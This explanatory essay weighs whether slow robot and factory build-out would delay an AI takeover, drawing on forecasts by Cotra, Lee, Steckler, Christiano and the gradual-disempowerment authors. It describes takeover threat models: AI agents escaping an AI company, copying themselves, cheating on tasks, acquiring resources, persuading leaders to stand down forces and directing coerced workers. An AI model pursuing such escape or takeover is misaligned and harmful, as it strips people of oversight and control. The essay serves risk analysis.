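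Broader tests show the same jump. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index. The best system on that index improved more than ninefold in three months, after improving 2.4-fold in the previous year. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. On five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system can now do 43% of the tasks at least four times out of five, up from 25% three months earlier.

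The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, which attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra beats the robot models again"), the best success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. The new model can tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier trials.

Humanoids are harder to control than robot arms. By August, Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller already trained to move the robot. At the time, no leading model could run a humanoid without such a controller. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test with a simulated humanoid. Each model practises ten household and industrial tasks,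 keeps only its own notes and code, and then attempts the tasks in unfamiliar rooms, so it can't easily succeed by memorising movements.

The results with robot arms are remarkable for systems that weren't built to control robots, but factories need much higher reliability. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 98% of the time. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found in February that warehouse robots already picked up varied objects with over 99% reliability, but in surroundings designed for them. No robot could assemble a piece of IKEA furniture. Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people, which matters less because they can work 20 hours a day.

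Rivière and Denain thought the main obstacle was transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without retraining. The autumn's results are encouraging on this point, since a general-purpose model starts with no training on the particular task. But *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, points out that such models take a long time between commands and may be less reliable than conventional robot software. The delay rules out tasks that need fast reactions, such as catching a falling tool, though not slower ones like folding a shirt.

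Predictions about which tasks will be hard for robots have often been wrong. The designer of a set of everyday challenges for robots expected some, such as turning a key or spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of touch. He admits in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he badly underestimated what cameras and simple grippers could do. A company beat the challenges within months, though its robots averaged only about 52% reliability.

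Output of humanoid robots is growing very fast from a small base. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Other estimates for the same period range from 19,100, the lowest figure in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), to more than 40,000 from China alone, which *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) attributes to a Chinese industry group.

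Forecasters disagree about how long such growth can last. The research firm Berg Insight expects annual shipments to reach 26 million by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). Shipments would have to double roughly every 19 months to get there from about 50,000 in 2026. They are currently doubling about every five months, so Berg Insight must expect growth to slow sharply. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots in use about four years after full automation begins.

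Few of today's humanoids do useful factory work. UBTECH, one of the larger Chinese makers, has teams of robots that sort, assemble and inspect parts, but only on trial production lines. The battery maker CATL claims its humanoids plug in battery connectors at human speed with 99% reliability. At Beijing's robot conference in August, some robots stacked boxes and others danced.

Price is a much smaller obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Binder's results hold up well even if robots cost several times the $30,000 he assumes, but they depend entirely on robots being able to do the work. The most important thing to watch is therefore how many new jobs robots can do reliably in ordinary factories, since sales may be rising only because more laboratories and theatres are buying robots.

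### The data-centre boom

AI data centres show how fast investors will build when they expect enormous profits. Investment in computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. That doubling time is at the fast end of Binder's range for today's production methods, even though people still do most of the building. However, the boom draws workers, steel and electricity from a much larger economy, while an automated economy would have to produce everything it used.

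Electricity supply would be hard to expand this quickly. *The Rise of AI*, a think-tank paper on energy, describes hundreds of planned data centres that would each use more than 300 megawatts and often take two or three years to build. By the early 2030s, digital demand could require as much as 1,000 extra terawatt-hours a year. The United States generates a little over 4,000, so the largest building boom in decades would add about a quarter to its supply in five or six years. In Binder's model, supply doubles in about four years. The Information reported around the end of 2025 that power companies planned to spend $1.1 trillion over five years, twice their previous rate, after two decades of almost flat demand.

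Memory chips have run short too. A reader of Binder's calculation thought the shortage was a good example of what happens when one industry tries to grow much faster than its suppliers. AI companies can place an order in a day, but a new chip factory takes years to build, so prices rise and other customers go without. The shortage supports the worry that a single component could hold up everything else, though high prices also give manufacturers a strong reason to expand.

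A shortage of funding could end the boom before a shortage of materials does. If spending on data centres, now around a trillion dollars a year, kept growing 2.5-fold annually, it would come close to the world's total output within five years. That growth therefore has to slow soon unless AI makes the world much richer, and it could slow sooner if investors lost confidence. A government could keep building through a financial panic if it believed its security was at stake, as governments do in wartime.

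### How hard the technologies are to build

Binder's estimate of a one-year doubling time assumes robots but no other new inventions. Many forecasts of rapid change depend on many more, such as the nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft in Cotra's fast scenario. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) objects that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become, but almost nobody has estimated how hard these inventions would be to develop. That difficulty matters because even a million brilliant researchers would need longer to develop a nuclear weapon than an axe.

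Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology and defining it precisely, specifying what the AI has to work with, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then estimating how long the AI workers would need. It found only one public example of this, Binder's work on a solar power system.

Such estimates can be right long before anyone builds the technology. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples like this one and that a list of failures might look much worse. Forecasters also don't need to predict everything a superintelligence might think of, which makes the task easier than it sounds. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology in three years, smarter ones could presumably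 do it at least as fast.

Until more people do this work, the later stages of an industrial explosion will remain much more speculative than the robot stage. Forethought's claim that machines might eventually double in days relies mostly on comparisons with insects and bacteria, and Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence. Binder's estimate of about a year relies on factories that already exist, so it should carry much more weight.

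## Whether humans could lose control before the machines are built

People can seize power over a country without rebuilding it. After a coup, the same power stations and lorries usually keep running under new leaders. So even if machines and buildings take decades to replace, an AI takeover might not take that long, depending on what the AI would need.

| What an AI might need | What it is for | New hardware |
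|---|---|---|
| Influence over people and institutions | Getting others to carry out its decisions | None beyond the computers it runs on |
| The means to defeat resistance | Stopping people from switching it off or taking power back | Little if armed forces already rely on AI or choose not to fight, but a lot if the AI has to build weapons |
| The ability to run without humans | Surviving if people stopped working or no longer existed | An enormous amount, including robots, mines, power stations and chip factories |

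The slow replacement of equipment would certainly delay an AI that wanted to do without humans and might delay one that had to defeat an army, but it would hardly delay one that worked through people.

AI could take control while it still needs humans to keep it running. No dictator can operate a country's power stations alone, but dictators rule because enough people obey them. Writing on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. That dependence would give AI a reason to keep people alive, but it is little reason to expect people to stay in charge.

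### How long AI would need human workers

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To make more copies of themselves, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. AI and robots would already have to be working throughout these industries, so intelligence alone wouldn't be enough. Self-sufficiency matters for the risk of extinction because an AI that killed everyone before achieving it would destroy itself too.

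In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, debated when AI would become self-sufficient. Cotra thought this was more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was fifty years, and he gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

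Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world always seem to take longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots needed no major breakthrough, and the company behind them has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't everywhere.

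Humanoid robots are much harder to build. They lack the fine sense of touch that lets a person pick something up without crushing it, and they wear out quickly. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Once somebody has a robot that can do what people do, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, durable ones.

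He also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

Cotra thinks robots mostly lack good brains rather than good bodies. Companies have a strong financial reason to teach AI the unwritten knowledge of chip engineers by training it on their work, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. A sufficiently capable AI could also do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

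The robot results of autumn 2026 support Cotra's view about brains, but they don't answer Lee's point about repairs. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including making the spare parts. Repairs then take up a fifth of the robots' work. If a repair takes 100 hours, the robots can do nothing but repair one another. Lee's objection is therefore decisive for fragile robots but would weaken quickly as they became sturdier.

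Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether robots will do the last small part of each job. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than using a robot that can do everything. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the leftover tasks at around the same time, as language models did with coding, essay writing and history. If Lee is right, AI would still need people in every mine and port even if robots did nearly all of the world's physical work.

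The number of people the AI needed would matter a great deal. Lee and Cotra both think AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces before robots could replace them, and Lee thinks this would be possible at least a decade earlier. He thinks such a society would need at least tens of millions of people because the work is so spread out. For example, only someone in Chile can free a stuck machine at a mine there. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today, but she can imagine the number falling to thousands.

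The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so an AI that needed tens of millions of them might need the cooperation of only about one in a hundred. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with taking orders from an AI. Some surely wouldn't, and a strike by the right chip engineers could do serious damage. But many workers would be doing their usual jobs for their usual pay, and might not know or care who had decided what they should produce. Cotra worries most about the stage when only thousands or hundreds of people are still necessary, because an AI could then get by with a few willing or coerced people.

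### Whether an AI could defeat resistance

Lee's wider case against a sudden takeover is about power more than labour. In an older article on Understanding AI, he argues that intelligence helps anyone trying to take over the world, but that they also need manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, none of which a rogue AI would have at the start. The discussion below the article includes a comparison with the European conquest of the Americas, which succeeded partly because the Europeans brought guns that would have taken them decades to make from scratch.

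Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, had argued that even AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat us if they came to outnumber us and control more resources. In reply, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers trying to build a modern army. Lee argued that this would take large factories, skilled staff and years of work. Officials would ask what the factories were for, employees would become suspicious, and a government would step in long before the army was a global threat.

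Lee's argument depends on the AI starting with no physical power and having to build it while people watch. He accepts that an AI already in charge of weapons and important infrastructure would be dangerous. He therefore proposes keeping AI out of those positions, which he considers more promising than trying to prevent anyone from ever creating a hostile AI. One reader objected that millions of people already take directions from software, for instance in warehouses and on the roads. Lee thought the examples were good, but had trouble seeing how an AI could go from causing traffic jams to ruling the world.

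In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) draws on experience as a company commander responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. Almost all of it would have kept working even if AI agents had controlled the entire internet and power grid. Most American military equipment is under guard, offline and useless without a crew. AI could take over the armed forces only after the military had replaced much of this equipment, and the military replaces equipment slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the system for commanding nuclear forces used floppy disks from the 1970s until 2019.

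The old equipment protects us here, which makes this the best argument that slow machine-building means a slow takeover. But Steckler also lists a way for AI to win without new weapons. It could get political or military leaders to order their forces to stand down, and the helicopters would then stay grounded whatever their age.

Steckler's overall estimate relies on combining the obstacles. An AI could overcome any one of them, but it would have to overcome them all in turn, which is improbable. For example, if there were five obstacles and the AI had an independent 50% chance of overcoming each, it would overcome all five about 3% of the time (0.5^5).

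The obstacles probably aren't independent, because an AI capable enough to overcome one is more likely to overcome the others. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the AI is very capable and has a 90% chance of overcoming each obstacle, and a 50% chance that it is weaker and has only a 10% chance of overcoming each. The average chance for each obstacle is still 50%, but the AI now overcomes all five about 30% of the time. A list of difficult steps is much less reassuring when they all depend mainly on how capable the AI is.

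Keeping AI out of powerful positions may also become harder. In a post about whether an AI company could overpower nations, Planned Obsolescence compares the problem to policing. Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already rely on it to find and fix security flaws quickly enough. A general who refused to use AI might keep the army safe from its own systems but lose to an enemy that used AI. Cotra describes a much later stage when every country depends on a fully automated military and AI systems could easily take over if they tried. Reaching that stage would require a lot of new equipment, but governments would buy it themselves.

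### Christiano's warning for the coming year

Paul Christiano thinks a takeover could come before any of that equipment exists. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen. A week earlier, he had told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of takeover within three years, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

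*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines the scenario Christiano has in mind, in which AI agents working inside an AI company gain effective control of it and copy themselves elsewhere. Billions of superhuman copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the American government.

Owners would replace only a small part of the world's equipment in a single year, so this scenario has to be possible with existing machines. It depends on the premise that an AI in control of the computers could also take control of the government, which Steckler denies.

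*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These events make the early steps of a takeover, such as escaping from a company, more believable, but they provide little evidence about whether AI agents could overthrow a government. Steckler warns against assuming that people who predicted the escapes must also be right about what comes next.

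The risk depends heavily on the later steps, as can be seen from Christiano's numbers. If a takeover required superintelligence, his 10% risk and his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year would imply a takeover that year in about 30% of the futures in which superintelligence arrived. Someone who agreed with him about superintelligence but expected a takeover in only one of ten such futures would put the risk at about 3%, which would still be alarming for a single year.

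He also worries that companies couldn't slow down safely once they saw trouble. According to Constantin, Christiano said unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their research on algorithms. A company that paused could lose its methods to a rival that carried on. Fixing this would take at least months and possibly a year, so he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now. If he is right, humanity could pass the point of no return during the race, before any AI had tried to take over. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistic that this will happen in 2027.

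### Physical means that bypass factories

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence could find ways to build physical power far faster than today's factories allow. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they helped to write, uses the board game Go as an example of how fast AI can overtake people. Within a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

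In the exchange with Lee, Cotra describes in general terms how an AI might skip ordinary robots. A superintelligence in a data centre could direct people and machines in laboratory research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. If that worked, it could give the AI physical force and self-sufficiency without the wait for existing lorries to be replaced. Cotra finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely.

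The argument depends on better thinking replacing most of the time people now spend on experiments. Go is weak evidence for this because a program can play millions of games on a computer, while a laboratory has to wait for real reactions and cells. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades. As Epoch AI complains, almost nobody has estimated how hard such inventions would be, so neither side has a good basis for confidence.

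### Losing control with nobody taking it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if AI improved steadily and no AI ever tried to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't work without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, a protection we rarely notice because we have always had it.

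| | Why it needs people now | What AI could change | Where that could lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend what they earn | AI does the work, so most income no longer goes to workers | The economy grows but serves other purposes, and people struggle to afford land and energy |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out | AI creates, selects and spreads ideas | Harmful ideas no longer depend on the survival of the people they harm |
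| State | People pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers | AI produces the tax revenue and does much of the governing and policing | The government has little reason to listen to its citizens |

American workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. A company that insisted on having people check every decision would lose business to competitors that let AI decide. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI still more necessary.

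AI could affect governments in much the way oil revenue does. A government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes depends less on its citizens and tends to be less accountable to them. But even a dictatorship needs police officers and soldiers, and they sometimes refuse orders. If AI did their work, the government would lose that restraint too. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws meant.

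One objection is that each system could keep the others in check. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because citizens would depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. Companies that profited from replacing people would also spend some of the profits influencing politicians and public opinion.

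Nobody in this account has to be malicious, and each step can look like an improvement. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Public services might get better and crime might fall. People could be richer than ever while losing their say over what the economy is for. They call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs.

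A gradual loss of control could still happen within twenty years. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His forecast is extreme, but under it the whole process would finish at about the time Lee first considers self-sufficient AI plausible.

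Christiano described a slow failure in 2019, when he thought sudden disempowerment was unlikely. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, machine learning makes us better at getting "what we can measure". A company can measure how long people spend on its app much more easily than whether the app makes them better off. If AI made every institution extremely good at hitting its targets, each could report success while things that nobody measured got worse.

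The other half of Christiano's account is less gradual. Training can favour systems that try to expand their own influence, just as competition favours companies that do. Such systems could spread quietly, come to dominate the institutions that use them, and then cause a sudden breakdown. In both his 2019 and 2026 views, people come to rely on AI they can't control, but he now thinks AI development itself could bring this about within months.

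### Objections to the gradual account

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people almost as onlookers, describing feedback loops that make the problem worse but hardly any that counteract it. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

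Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. Disempowerment might therefore advance at different speeds, or reverse in some places. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI. This break could happen before such AI exists.

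Jedlička is probably right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as governments get better at predicting and stopping unrest. They also expect competition to put cautious countries at a disadvantage. If some countries limited AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be those whose citizens had the least influence.

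Beren Millidge, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that owning shares in AI companies would keep people powerful if nobody needed their labour. He argues that ownership offers poor protection when the economy changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect, because the aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable and the people who displaced them were human, but it shows that a group can lose its influence while keeping its property.

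The speed of physical change matters more to this account than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. AI can replace accountants and civil servants using little more than computers, but it needs robots to replace builders, nurses and riot police. Suppose half of all wages pay for work that people could do remotely. If AI took over that half and nothing else changed, workers' share of national income would fall from 60% to 30%. That would be a large loss, but the economy would still need human workers, and the government would still need soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Slow progress in robotics therefore delays complete disempowerment for longer than it delays a large loss of influence.

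### Whether a slow takeover would be safer

More time helps people only if they notice the danger and can still respond. A ten-year takeover would easily leave room for Christiano's 6 to 12 months for fixing security, but a one-month takeover would not. Steckler similarly expects the world to become more alert to AI's risks while the physical obstacles hold AI back. But with each year of delay, hospitals, banks and armies also come to rely more heavily on AI, which makes it harder to switch off.

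A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose the first warning clear enough to make governments act has a 20% chance of arriving each year. A response in the first year has a 90% chance of working, but growing dependence lowers that chance every year afterwards.

| Course of events | Chance that people respond successfully |
|---|---|
| Takeover is complete within a year | 18% |
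| Slow takeover, with the response 10 percentage points less likely to work each year | 55% |
| Slow takeover, with the response 30 percentage points less likely to work each year | 31% |

The slow takeover is safer in both cases, but by a smaller margin when dependence grows quickly. In the middle row, more than four fifths of the benefit comes from warnings in the first four years. By the ninth year, a response has only a 10% chance of working.

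The assumption that clear warnings will keep coming may be too optimistic. OpenAI didn't begin to disclose the May escapes until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that things were worse than they had thought. A violent attack would be unmistakable, but in gradual disempowerment the warning might be that a ministry had stopped overruling its AI's advice, which could simply mean that the advice was good. Mowshowitz notes that there may be no single moment when control passes to AI.

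A slow takeover therefore seems safer than a sudden one, but mainly if people use the early years well. Lee's remedy of not putting AI in charge of weapons and infrastructure is much easier to apply before an army or a power company has reorganised itself around AI. Kulveit and colleagues also want laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, and taxes on AI revenue to support human work. They expect such measures to be stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. They don't think anyone has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment altogether.

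Better measurement could make the point of no return easier to notice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions it makes, and its role in courts and security forces. Cotra wants someone to map the industries that keep AI running and count the people they still need. If that number fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, people would have lost most of their power to stop AI by refusing to work, even if every government still appeared to be in charge.
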